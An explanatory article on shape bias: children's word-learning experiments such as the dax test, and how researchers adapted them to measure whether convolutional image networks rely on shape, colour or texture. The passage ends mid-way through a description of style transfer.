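# Shape bias in convolutional networks: testing neural networks with experiments from cognitive psychology

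## The shape bias in children, and the networks it was tested on

Shape bias is the tendency to name or classify things by shape when another property, such as colour or texture, would give a different answer. Developmental psychologists introduced the term to describe young children, who usually extend a newly learned object name to other things of the same shape. Since 2017, researchers have run versions of the psychologists' experiment on convolutional networks, a family of image-recognition programs, to find out which properties of a picture the networks rely on.

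### The dax experiment

The experiment grew out of a puzzle about how children learn words. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a traveller who watches a speaker of an unknown language point into the distance and say "Gavagai!" The word might mean a whole animal, its tail, softness, or a tail on green grass, and the traveller can't tell which from the pointing alone. A child learning a first language faces the same uncertainty with every new noun. According to *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2002), developmental psychologists favoured for two decades the idea that children have built-in constraints that rule out most candidate meanings in advance. The people who discovered children's preference for shape came to think it was not built in, although it looks like a good candidate for such a constraint.

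Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published the original experiment in 1988. According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, an experimenter showed a three-year-old a U-shaped blue wooden toy, about two inches across, and said "This is a dax." The experimenter then brought out seven other toys. Some had the shape of the dax but a different size, some had its shape but a surface of cloth or sponge, and some matched it in size and texture but had a different shape. In this account, the experimenter sometimes held up one toy and asked whether it was a dax, and sometimes held up two and asked which of them was. Some of the size differences were large. Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), who later copied the procedure in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, give the ratio of the sizes as 1 to 1.25 to 4. Even so, two-year-olds, three-year-olds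 and adults all tended to extend the name to objects of the same shape and to disregard size and texture.

As a control, Landau, Smith and Jones showed children the same objects without naming the first toy, and asked which one "goes together with" or "matches" it. The preference for shape did not appear, so the children were not simply finding shape more eye-catching than everything else.

In a later version of the experiment, Diesendruck and Bloom (2003), in *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?*, showed Israeli three-year-olds four sets of invented objects, each with a target and three candidates: one matched the target only in shape, one only in colour and one only in material. Children who heard a new name for the target picked the shape match in 3.1 of the 4 sets on average, where guessing would give 1.33. Children who heard no name and had to say which object "goes with" the target picked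 it in 1.9, which does not differ reliably from guessing. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992), in a reply to Landau and her co-authors, summarise that group's evidence that by age three children apply a new adjective to objects that share a colour or texture, and rely on shape only for count nouns, the nouns that can follow "a".

### Teaching the bias to 17-month-olds

If the preference comes from learning names, teaching children the right names should produce it early. In 2002 Smith and her co-authors tested this with sixteen 17-month-olds, who at that age do not yet extend names systematically by shape. Eight of them came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and played with objects named wif, zup, dax and lug. Each made-up name covered two objects that shared a shape and differed in everything else. The experimenter said each name at least ten times in a five-minute session, and halfway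 through showed the child an object of a different shape and said, for example, that it was not a wif. The other eight children had no training.

In week 8 the experimenter held up a familiar object, repeated its name and asked for another one from a choice of three new objects. The trained children chose the object with the same shape 88% of the time and the untrained children 36%, where guessing would give 33%. This result shows only that the trained children had learned the names they were taught, such as "zup". The week 9 test used objects and names that no child had met before. The trained children still chose by shape on 70% of trials, against 34% for the untrained children, so learning four words had led them to expect that objects with the same name generally have the same shape.

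More surprisingly, the training also helped children learn object names outside the lab. Parents filled in a checklist of the words their child could say at the start and again in week 8. The trained children had gained an average of 41.4 object names and the untrained children 13.8, while the two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

Parents who bring a child to a word-learning study every week may start coaching at home, so Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment in which all 24 children had regular sessions. One group repeated the original training, hearing names for same-shape categories. A second was trained on two categories organised by colour and two by texture. A third played with the same-shape pairs without hearing them named. All three groups learned how their own objects went together, but only the first went on to extend new names by shape, doing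 so on 65% of trials, compared with 34% for the group with mixed categories and 32% for the group that heard no names. The first group's object vocabulary also grew more than that of either other group. The size of this vocabulary effect is somewhat uncertain because each group had only eight children and parents counted the words, but later work supports its direction. *Week-long practice matching 2D objects by shape improves 3D shape bias* (Carvalho and Smith, 2018) reports a stronger bias and faster vocabulary growth after children spent a week matching flat pictures by shape on an iPad.

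### Trained attention or a sign of kind

Smith's group explains all this by trained attention. Most early nouns, such as "ball" and "cup", name categories of similarly shaped things. A child hears "this is a ..." hundreds of times, and shape matters nearly every time. The child therefore learns to attend to shape automatically on hearing the phrase, without reasoning about what objects are or what they are for.

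Smith, Jones and Landau (1996), in *Naming in young children*, tested the claim that reasoning plays no part in young children's naming. They built gadgets out of a base with smaller parts attached, and in some experiments showed people a function that needed either the base or the parts. Adults took account of the function when deciding which other gadgets had the same name and when judging which were alike. Three-year-olds took account of it when judging likeness, so they had understood it, but it did not change how they named the gadgets. Making the bases bigger, and so more conspicuous, did change their naming.

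Other psychologists, including Paul Bloom, think children use shape to infer what kind of thing an object is. On their view, a child takes a count noun to name a kind of object and treats shape as good evidence of kind, because things with the same function or biology tend to have the same form. The two accounts make different predictions for tasks in which nobody names the object. If naming drives attention to shape, the preference for shape should disappear, but if children use shape to infer kinds, it should remain whenever the question is about kinds. Diesendruck and Bloom pointed out that "which one goes with this?" is not a question about kinds.

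They therefore added a group of three-year-olds who heard no name and had to find the object "of the same kind". These children chose the shape match on an average of 3.2 of 4 sets, about as often as the children who heard a name (3.1). Two-year-olds gave nearly the same result (3.1 and 2.9). In a further study, the experimenter told children a fact about the target and asked which other object it was also true of. Children chose the shape match more often for facts related to what kind of object the target was, such as which factory made it (2.7 of 4), than for incidental facts about its history, such as that it was a present from an uncle (2.0).

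This is good evidence that by two and a half the bias is not confined to naming. It is much weaker evidence about where the bias comes from, as Diesendruck and Bloom acknowledge. Their two-year-olds averaged two years and eight months, more than a year older than the children Smith's group trained. A child could learn from nouns that shape matters and then, a year later, apply the lesson to kinds in general. *The shape of thought*, a 2008 review, argues against that reading. Its abstract holds that the bias emerges early and originates in children's general understanding of language and the world.

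Experiments on whether children extend names by shape or by function have given conflicting results. In some, children as old as five go by shape even when the function differs, and in others two-year-olds go by function. Bloom suggests that the result depends on whether the function looks intended. Many objects can wipe up water simply because of their material, but a tool that paints four parallel lines was presumably made to do so, and children let this second sort of function override shape. This fits the view that children are trying to identify what kind of thing an object is. Bloom's explanation came after the data, although Diesendruck and Bloom cite later studies that are consistent with it.

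In 2005, Cimpian and Markman raised a more radical objection in *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning*, arguing that the experiments themselves produce the bias. They criticised a group of studies in which a child hears a new word for a familiar object, such as a birthday cake, and must apply it to either a similarly shaped top hat or a pie, neither of which is a good answer. Using colour pictures of such objects, they found that children aged three to five preferred the shape match (71%, with chance at 50%) only when the shapes were very simple and the objects were shown alone. With slightly more complex shapes, or with a natural background, the figure fell to between 46% and 54%. When another group of children could put a sticker on a blank sheet to show that neither object was right, the preference disappeared even for the simple shapes.

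The 71% comes from only twelve children, with four trials each. That experiment also set shape against category membership, whereas the dax experiment sets shape against size and texture in objects that belong to no category the child knows. The objection therefore does not refute the 1988 result, but it does show how a forced choice can mislead. A subject who must pick one of two poor matches will pick one, and the experimenter can then report a preference even though the subject may have none.

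### When the bias weakens

By 2019 there were three decades of such studies, and Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues tried to make sense of the disagreements in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. They are not neutral, since Smith is a co-author and much of the evidence is their own. They concede that the earliest experiments would not meet present standards for sample size and statistical power, but conclude that the effect is robust, that the number of words a child can say predicts it better than age does, and that it has many causes.

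Much of the review covers conditions that weaken the shape bias or replace it with another preference. When an object has eyes, English-speaking three-year-olds look for a match in texture as well as shape. When a non-solid substance is called "some dax" instead of "a dax", they choose by material. Children shown a squashy object accept matches in either shape or material when the experimenter asks about one candidate at a time, but choose by shape when they must pick between two. A warm-up round with balls of PlayDough pushes later choices towards material, while one with rubber ducks pushes them towards shape. Sixteen-month-olds in a highchair, where they usually encounter food, choose by material more than those at a table do.

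Children also differ from one another. Those who know many names for solid things defined by their material, such as "chalk" and "ice", show less shape bias with new solid objects. In some studies, children who were late to talk had a weak shape bias, and a few of them strongly preferred texture. Kucker and colleagues take all of this as support for the view that the shape bias is learned. In their account, children pick up whatever regularities connect the words they hear with the things they see, and the situation determines which regularity they apply. The shape bias is then a best first guess about a new category, which children can revise as they learn more. One more example can be enough to change the guess. *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format in a novel noun generalization* (2025) reports that most preschoolers extended a name by shape after one example,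 but many turned to texture after seeing two examples of the same category side by side.

A shape bias may not develop in every learner that can see objects and learn their names. Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills gave the dax test to Gable, a five-year-old Border Collie who could reliably fetch 43 toys by name. After ten minutes with a new toy and its name, Gable chose the object of the right size on ten trials out of ten, but the object of the right shape on only one out of eight. After 39 days with the toy, he tended to choose by texture. Van der Zee and colleagues attribute the human shape bias to the evolution of human vision, but results from one dog are weak support for that explanation.

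### What a convolutional network is

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. A convolutional network is a long calculation that turns those numbers into a guess about what the photograph shows. Its basic component is the filter, a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. Then it shifts the filter along and repeats this until it has covered the picture. The sums form a new grid that shows where the image contains the filter's pattern. For example, a filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right gives large sums wherever a dark area meets a lighter one to its right. The weights stay the same at every position, so the filter responds to an edge in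 the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

Each layer applies many filters side by side and, in most designs, replaces negative sums with zero. The next layer's filters run over the resulting maps instead of the raw pixels, so they can pick out combinations of simpler patterns, such as two edges that meet in a corner or evenly spaced stripes. A modern network stacks dozens of these layers.

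Each number in a map depends on only a part of the photograph, which is called its receptive field. With filters three pixels wide, that part is 3 pixels across in the first layer, 5 in the second and 7 in the third. Networks widen it faster by moving some filters two or more pixels at a time. If layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and moves them in steps of $s_l$, the width of the receptive field is

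$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{l-1}, \qquad r_0 = 1,$$

so three layers with steps of two reach 3, 7 and 15 pixels. This matters for shape and texture. A patch of fur fits inside a modest receptive field, whereas the outline of a whole cat usually fits only inside the much wider fields of later layers. A wide field makes the outline available to the network, but it does not guarantee that the network uses it.

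After the last of these layers, many networks average each map down to a single number. The resulting list is the image's feature vector, which has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network common in research on shape bias. Experimenters can compare the feature vectors of two images to see how similar the network's treatment of them is, with no category names involved. To name the image, the network computes a class score for every category it knows: it multiplies the entries of the feature vector by a set of weights belonging to that category and adds them up. A standard formula (the softmax) converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities,

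$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

and the category with the highest probability is the network's answer.

A network's weights start as random numbers, so its first guesses are worthless. During training, a program feeds in labelled photographs, measures how little probability the network gave to the correct label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised it. After many passes through the photographs, the guesses become good. The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so it determines the initial weights and usually the order of the photographs. Two networks with the same design and training photographs but different seeds end up with different weights, often at almost the same accuracy.

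Most of this research uses photographs from ImageNet, which computer scientists collected from the web and online workers labeled. The standard version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, including goldfish, teapots and more than a hundred breeds of dog. The network's only guidance is the label, which doesn't specify whether to recognize a teapot by its spout, its glaze or the kitchen table underneath.

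This is Quine's problem again. In machine learning, anything that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit its evidence equally well is called an inductive bias. Part of a network's inductive bias comes from its design, such as the use of the same small filters across the whole image, and part comes from the training procedure. When a network trained on ImageNet is given a new object, what it has already learned also acts as a bias, much as seven weeks of play with wifs and zups changed how a toddler generalised the next new word.

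Ordinary photographs rarely reveal that preference. In this field, a cue is any property of the pictured object that can indicate its category. In a photograph of a cat, the cues nearly always indicate the same category, since the cat-shaped outline has cat fur inside it. A network could label such photographs correctly using either the outline or the fur, and its accuracy would look the same.

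## Shape against colour: the children's test given to networks

Testing whether a network relies on shape or colour requires pictures in which the two cues disagree. Developmental psychologists had been making suitable objects for decades, and Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), at the AI laboratory DeepMind, used some of them in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*. They ran a version of the dax test on networks trained on ImageNet and found that the networks matched objects by shape more often than by colour.

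### Turning the dax test into a measurement

Their method has four steps and doesn't require interpreting the network's millions of weights. First, the experimenter proposes a property of the network that people can put into words, such as "it groups objects by shape more than by colour". Second, the experimenter uses this property to predict behaviour. In this example, the network should give a new object the label of something with the same shape, even when another candidate has the same colour. Third, the experimenter collects a small set of probe images that could show the prediction is wrong. Fourth, the experimenter runs the trained network on those images.

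One obstacle is that an ImageNet network can answer only with one of its 1,000 training categories, and "dax" is not among them. Ritter and colleagues got round this with one-shot learning, in which a program must learn a category from a single labelled example. The simplest version is nearest-neighbour classification. The program runs each labelled example $x_i$ through the network and stores its feature vector $f(x_i)$. Given a new image $\hat{x}$, it finds the stored vector at the smallest distance $d$ and copies that example's label:

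$$\hat{y} = y_j, \qquad j = \arg\min_i \, d\big(f(\hat{x}), f(x_i)\big).$$

The feature vectors came from Inception, a convolutional network designed at Google. Its weights stayed fixed, so the new "word" was only a label attached to a stored vector.

Ritter and colleagues also tested Matching Networks, a system from Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*. A Matching Network compares the new image with all the labelled examples and turns the similarities into weights that add up to one. If $c$ is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles), example $i$ gets the weight

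$$a_i = \frac{e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\, g(x_i))}}{\sum_j e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\, g(x_j))}},$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the networks that compute the vectors. The probability of a label is the total weight of the examples that carry it. Vinyals and colleagues trained the system on one small matching problem after another, each with a few categories and a few examples, so that training resembled the eventual test. They held back 118 ImageNet categories and then asked for a choice among five of them after one example of each. Nearest-neighbour matching with Inception was right 87.6% of the time and Matching Networks 93.2%.

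In one of Ritter and colleagues' triplets, the probe is a silver tuning fork, the shape match is a black tuning fork, and the colour match is a silver guitar capo, a clamp that goes across the strings. The program stores the black fork and the capo under different labels, then has to label the silver fork. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the silver fork's feature vector is 11 units from the black fork's and 14 from the capo's. The black fork is the nearest neighbour, so this triplet counts as a choice by shape. A Matching Network with cosine similarities of 0.8 for the black fork and 0.6 for the capo would also choose by shape, giving the two labels probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45.

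The shape-bias score is the share of such choices among all $N$ triplets:

$$B_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = y_i^{\text{shape}}\big],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the probe gets the shape match's label and 0 if it gets the colour match's. A score of 0.5 means that the two cues win equally often. The margin of victory makes no difference, so distances of 11 and 14 count for no more than distances of 11 and 11.1.

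### What the networks chose

Ritter and colleagues used two sets of triplets. The 50 laboratory triplets show objects from experiments with children, and Linda Smith's laboratory at Indiana University supplied the pictures. The other 30 triplets use photographs from the web, each showing one object on a white background, and the researchers picked probes that were unlikely to appear in ImageNet. Inception scored 0.68 on the laboratory triplets and 0.97 on the web triplets, and Matching Networks scored 0.70 and 1.0.

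The near-perfect web scores can reflect more than a preference for shape. In the tuning-fork triplet, the shape match is another tuning fork, so anything else that tuning forks have in common also favours that match. The laboratory objects give a cleaner test because they belong to no familiar category. On these, the score of 0.68 means 34 triplets out of 50, a real but not overwhelming preference for shape.

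Section 5.1 of the original paper mistakenly swaps the definitions. It describes the shape match as similar to the probe in colour but not in shape, and the colour match as similar in shape but not in colour. Read literally, that would make 0.68 a preference for colour. The tuning-fork example shows that Ritter and colleagues meant the reverse, and two of them, Barrett and Ritter, give the correct definitions in a plain-language account, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks using Cognitive Psychology* (2017). However, that account overstates the result when it reports a bias towards shape "rather than colour or texture", because the experiment had no texture match.

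Ritter and colleagues also compared 15 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Scores on the laboratory triplets averaged 0.628, with a standard deviation of 0.049, although the networks classified photographs about equally well. They call this great variation, but one standard deviation is only about two and a half triplets out of 50. If every network had chosen shape at random with probability 0.628 on each triplet, the standard deviation would have been larger, at $\sqrt{0.628 \times 0.372 / 50} \approx 0.068$. A few near ties that fall differently from seed to seed could therefore produce the whole spread. Barrett and Ritter's advice to test many networks before drawing conclusions, as psychologists test many people, holds either way. A gap of 0.05 between two single networks is very little evidence about their designs.

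The score rose early in training and then kept fluctuating. The early rise suggests that the networks learned at least part of the preference from the photographs and labels. The feature-computing parts of Matching Networks start with the weights of a trained Inception network, and Ritter and colleagues found that Matching Networks inherit its bias. The scores of 0.70 and 1.0 therefore do not independently confirm the Inception result.

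### Is this how children learn words?

Ritter and colleagues also proposed Matching Networks as a model of human word learning. Earlier models used simplified inputs, but this one learns new categories from real photographs. It shows a shape bias that grows stronger as it learns, much as older children are more biased than younger ones. They predicted that the strength of the bias would vary from person to person and over development, but that among people who learn words at an adult level, it would be unrelated to how well they learn them.

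Evidence from children is inconclusive. *Investigating the shape bias in typically developing children and children with autism* reports no significant correlation between shape bias and language scores in the typically developing group, probably because those children differed little in their bias. Such small differences fit poorly with the prediction of variation between people. In the autistic group, a stronger bias went with a larger vocabulary ($r = 0.45$ at one visit). None of these children learned words as adults do, so the prediction about adult-level learners remains untested. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a meta-analysis of 71 studies, confirms that the human bias exists but describes its size and generality across cultures as disputed, so it is hard to say how strong a network's bias should be to count as human-like.

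The proposal has a more basic problem. The children in the original experiment preferred shape only when they heard a name, and a nearest-neighbour program can't show that difference. The distance between two feature vectors is the same whether or not anyone has labelled one of them, so the network's test resembles the children's no-name condition at least as much as the naming one. ImageNet training does, in a sense, involve thousands of hours' worth of names, but the test doesn't depend on hearing one.

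Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, also objected to the amount of experience the networks were given. ImageNet supplies about 1,200 labelled examples per category, whereas a child typically develops a shape bias while knowing no more than 50 to 100 object words.

### How few examples are enough

Feinman and Lake therefore adapted the training and tests that Smith's group had given to 17-month-olds for use with very small networks. Every artificial object had a shape, a colour and a texture, and only the shape determined its name. In the harder test, all the shapes, colours and textures were new. The network was given an example and three candidates, one matching the example in shape, one in colour and one in texture. Its choice was the candidate that produced internal activity most similar to the example's. Guessing would select the shape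 match 33% of the time. Feinman and Lake set the threshold for a substantial shape bias at 70%, close to what the trained toddlers had achieved.

The simplest network took 60 binary digits as input rather than pictures, with 20 digits each for shape, colour and texture. These fed a single layer of 30 units. Before training, the network chose shape on 35% of trials, colour on 33% and texture on 32%. After training on four categories with three examples each, it chose shape on 80%. A small convolutional network had a harder task because it had to extract shape from pictures of coloured polygons. It needed eight categories with six examples each to reach 75%, or four categories with twelve examples each to reach 70%. Both networks trained on far less data than ImageNet contains, although the convolutional network went through its pictures 400 times.

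When Feinman and Lake painted textures directly onto the polygons, a convolutional network with random weights already showed a shape bias. They moved texture into a fourth channel, alongside red, green and blue, to remove this bias. The untrained network then chose shape on 38% of trials, colour on 42% and texture on 20%. A shape score is therefore poor evidence of learning unless it is compared with the score of an untrained network.

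Feinman and Lake also trained the same convolutional network to name objects by colour. It developed a colour bias, reaching 73%, from just two categories with three examples of each. The bias therefore depended on which property the names went with. Colour was easier to learn than shape because a single pixel can reveal it, while a shape has to be pieced together from many.

In a last experiment, they looked for a link between shape bias and vocabulary. They trained 20 networks to give shape, colour and texture names together, in roughly the proportions found in young children's vocabularies. Networks whose shape choices increased more also learned more shape-based names ($r = 0.76$), and an earlier study of eight toddlers had found a similar correlation ($r = 0.81$). The correlation in networks doesn't show that the bias speeds up word learning, because both quantities would rise together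 in any network that was getting better at representing shape. Smith's group could argue that the bias speeds up word learning in their toddlers because they had control groups.

*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) reached a similar conclusion about names with a different method, but explicitly disagreed with Ritter and colleagues about the cause of the bias. The learner was a program with a convolutional network for vision, which moved around a simulated room and earned a reward for bumping into the object that matched a one-word instruction. For example, after training in which "dax" always meant a black pencil, the program was told "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. A program that had learned eight colour words and no shape words chose by colour, and so did one that had learned eight of each.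 A clear shape bias appeared only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues infer that the shape bias of ImageNet networks comes mostly from ImageNet's categories, which depend on shape far more than on colour, and not from the convolutional design.

### Photographs with the brightness reversed

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues argued against a built-in shape bias in a different way in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). They considered a few dozen triplets too few, so they measured accuracy on negative images, in which every pixel value $x$ (on a scale from 0 to 1) becomes $1 - x$. This keeps the outlines in place but swaps light and dark and changes colours to their opposites. In their earlier experiment on German traffic signs, reported in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*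 (2017), ten people's accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 97.3% on negatives, while a convolutional network's fell from 98.5% to 12.7%.

The 2018 experiments used one small convolutional design, trained in three ways, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cars and birds (CIFAR-10). The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

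| Training images | Digits: ordinary | Digits: negative | Photographs: ordinary | Photographs: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 99.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 38.7 |
| Ordinary and negative | 99.5 | 99.5 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| Ordinary, and negative with the wrong label | 99.5 | 0 | 75.4 | 4.2 |

In the last row, every negative image was labelled as the next category in the list, so a negative car counted as a bird. The network could not solve this task from shape alone, because the same shape had two different labels depending on its brightness. It still learned the task, and gave the shifted label to 75.7% of new negative photographs. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks "do not intrinsically display shape bias". This is convincing as a claim about the design, because the same design can learn either to ignore brightness or to depend on it, with nearly the same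 accuracy on ordinary images.

The arithmetic of a filter makes the difficulty with negatives less mysterious. A filter with weights $w_k$ turns a patch of pixels $x_k$ into the sum $\sum_k w_k x_k$. On the negative it gives

$$\sum_k w_k (1 - x_k) = \sum_k w_k - \sum_k w_k x_k.$$

In a typical edge filter, the positive and negative weights cancel, so inverting the image only changes the sign of the filter's sum. If the layer then replaces negative sums with zero, a filter that responded to an edge in the original image outputs zero there in the negative. Other filters must detect the edge instead, but training only on white digits on black does not require the network to link those filters to the right digit.

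This is also why the result doesn't contradict that of Ritter and colleagues. A network that fails on a negative image of a 7 has failed to recognise a shape without its usual brightness pattern. It has not chosen colour over shape, because the image has no competing answer based on colour. Low accuracy on negatives is therefore closer to a measure of feature reliance, the loss of accuracy when a familiar cue is missing, than of a preference between two cues. The networks that Ritter and colleagues tested had also learned from photographs of objects in many colours, which makes colour less useful for identifying the category.

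The same experiments show how a network can learn to ignore brightness. Hosseini and colleagues trained networks on all the ordinary digits and on negatives of nine of them, then tested them on negatives of the tenth. Accuracy was 97.7% with batch normalisation, a step that keeps rescaling each layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread during training, but 0% without it. Guessing would have given 10%, so the network without it had probably learned that a light background rules out the tenth digit. Training on negatives of letters also helped, if there were enough of them. A network trained on ordinary and negative letters but only on ordinary digits recognised 99.8% of negative digits. With just 10 to 100 negative letters, accuracy on negative digits dropped from 28.3% to 0%, perhaps because the network had learned to associate a light background with letters.

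Newer systems also tend to favour shape over colour, but how strongly depends on the task and how the objects are presented. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025), Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested three models that accept both pictures and text (versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude) with photographs of toy blocks in ten shapes and four colours. In one task, the model learned that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and then had to name a yellow cube. On average the models favoured shape, more strongly with photographs than with written descriptions. But when asked to find the odd one out, two of the three showed a stronger shape bias with text. Mentioning colour before shape in the written descriptions shifted answers towards colour.

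### Texture in place of colour

None of these experiments tests shape against texture, the surface pattern of an object. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that ImageNet networks classify by texture when an image combines the shape of one category with the texture of another. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, suspected that the images contributed to this result. In Geirhos's images the texture covers the background as well as the object, so a cat with elephant skin appears against a background of elephant skin. In the children's experiments, the texture covers only the object.

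Tartaglini and colleagues arranged Geirhos's images into triplets, each with a reference image, a shape match and a texture match. They counted the match whose feature vector was more similar to the reference's as the network's choice. Then they faded the background to white in six steps. With the background intact, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose shape on 2% of trials, compared with about 20% in the original test, in which the network names the category of each image. Copying the children's triplet format therefore did not bring out a shape bias, and if anything made the network choose shape less often.

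The white background changed the outcome. Once it had fully replaced the texture, all the models chose shape more often than texture. ResNet-50 only just did so, while several others, including one trained on video from a camera on a child's head, chose shape 70 to 80% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained without any labels came close to 100%. Tartaglini and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original naming procedure for the models trained with labels and found much the same pattern. Changing the distance measure also made little difference.

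A model might match two images with the same outline in the same place simply because many of their pixels coincide. This is a serious worry because a ResNet-50 with random weights also had a fairly strong shape bias. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore varied the size and position of the objects. The models still chose shape more often than texture at every size, but less decisively for large objects. With objects in the centre, scores ranged from 90 to 100% at a fifth of the original size and from 60 to 100% at full size. Texture may count for more in larger objects because more of their surface is visible.

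Their third experiment most resembled the children's test. It combined 16 simple new shapes with 16 photographed textures to make 256 objects and 57,600 triplets. Shape scores were generally lower than for the familiar categories, and some models switched to preferring texture when the objects were large. With objects in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 stayed near 50%, which makes this the fairest of the three tests. In it, the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose shape more often than the untrained one, so it had learned something about shape that carried over to unfamiliar objects.

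The shape matches in all three experiments were exact copies of the reference shape, which makes the task easy in one respect. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that children, too, usually see simple shapes with exact matches, so they need to know that shape is what counts, but they don't need to analyse how an object's parts fit together. A network can likewise do well on these triplets without representing shape in a sophisticated way.

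The white background also does not explain why people and networks differ on the original images, where people mostly go by shape even though texture covers the background. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating the object from its surroundings. They also suggest that the people may have had a hint, because they answered by clicking on one of 16 icons that were drawings of shapes.

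## Shape against texture: images with the form of one thing and the surface of another

Before researchers tested networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, two lines of work had suggested that a network could classify most ImageNet photographs without using the object's outline. One began as an attempt to generate textures, and the other as an attempt to build a network whose decisions people could follow.

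### Classifying photographs without the outline

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted a program that could take one picture of pebbles and produce new pictures of similar pebbles. A texture, as they define it, has the same statistics everywhere in the image, so a description of it should record which features occur together and leave out where they occur. They ran the picture through VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and compared every pair of maps in a layer. For maps $i$ and $j$, they multiplied the two values at each position $k$ and added up the products:

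$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}.$$

The resulting table is the layer's Gram matrix. An entry is large when two filters respond strongly in the same places. Suppose an image has only three positions, and two maps have the values 1, 0, 2 and 3, 0, 1. Their entry is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5, and it is still 5 if the positions are reordered the same way in both maps.

To generate a new texture, the program starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels until its Gram matrices nearly match those of the original. Many natural textures came out almost indistinguishable from the originals, but brick walls and other very regular patterns did not. When Gatys and colleagues used a photograph of an object instead, the result kept small pieces of the object but jumbled their arrangement.

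They then tried linear decoding, which means training a simple classifier on a frozen network's internal activity to find out what information it contains. A classifier that received only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last layer of feature maps had the right ImageNet label among its five best guesses for 87.7% of photographs, compared with 88.6% for the complete network. Discarding the positions of the features therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

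This is weaker evidence for texture than it looks. By the formula for receptive fields, each value in that last layer depends on a region 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel photographs. A single feature could therefore respond to the outline of a whole cat, and the Gram matrix would preserve that response.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, closed this loophole. They took ResNet-50 and replaced many of its three-pixel filters with one-pixel filters, so that even the last layer had receptive fields only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The result, which they named a BagNet, scores each small patch separately and averages the scores over the image. If $f(x_p)$ is the feature vector of patch $p$ and $w_c$ holds the weights for category $c$, the class score is

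$$z_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot f(x_p).$$

This sum does not depend on where a patch lies or what is next to it. Yet with 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the image's area, the right label was among the network's five best guesses for 87.6% of photographs. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a network from 2012. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

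Because the scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could find the patches that contributed most. The BagNets often identified tench, a large fish, by the holder's fingers against a greenish background, and flamingos by their beaks. Beaks and fingers are small shapes, not textures in the ordinary sense. The BagNet results show that small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet images, but leave open whether surface patterns would be enough. The literature on texture bias often conflates the two.

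VGG-16 seems to work rather like a BagNet. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs by matching Gram matrices, while people found many of the scrambled images very hard. But this kind of scrambling is designed to preserve the features that VGG networks compute, and it does not work for ResNets.

A second comparison avoids the problem. Brendel and Bethge covered several separate parts of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, if the parts are far enough apart, covering them all changes the class score by exactly the sum of the separate changes. In VGG-16 this was nearly true for parts more than 30 pixels apart. It was less true in deeper and more accurate networks, so those networks take more account of how distant parts combine.

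None of these experiments puts texture and shape in conflict, so a network might have enough texture information to identify an object and still classify it by its outline.

### How to put elephant skin on a cat

The same three researchers developed a technique for separating shape from texture. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. They used it to render a row of houses in Tübingen in the styles of van Gogh and Munch, but it can also give a photographed cat the texture of elephant skin.

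The program runs the cat photograph through VGG-19 and records the activity in one fairly late layer, position by position. This record is the "content". It runs the elephant skin through the same network and records the Gram matrices of five layers, from early to late. These are the "style". Then it starts from random noise and measures how far the noise is from the cat's content and from the skin's style. The total error is

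$$L = \alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}},$$

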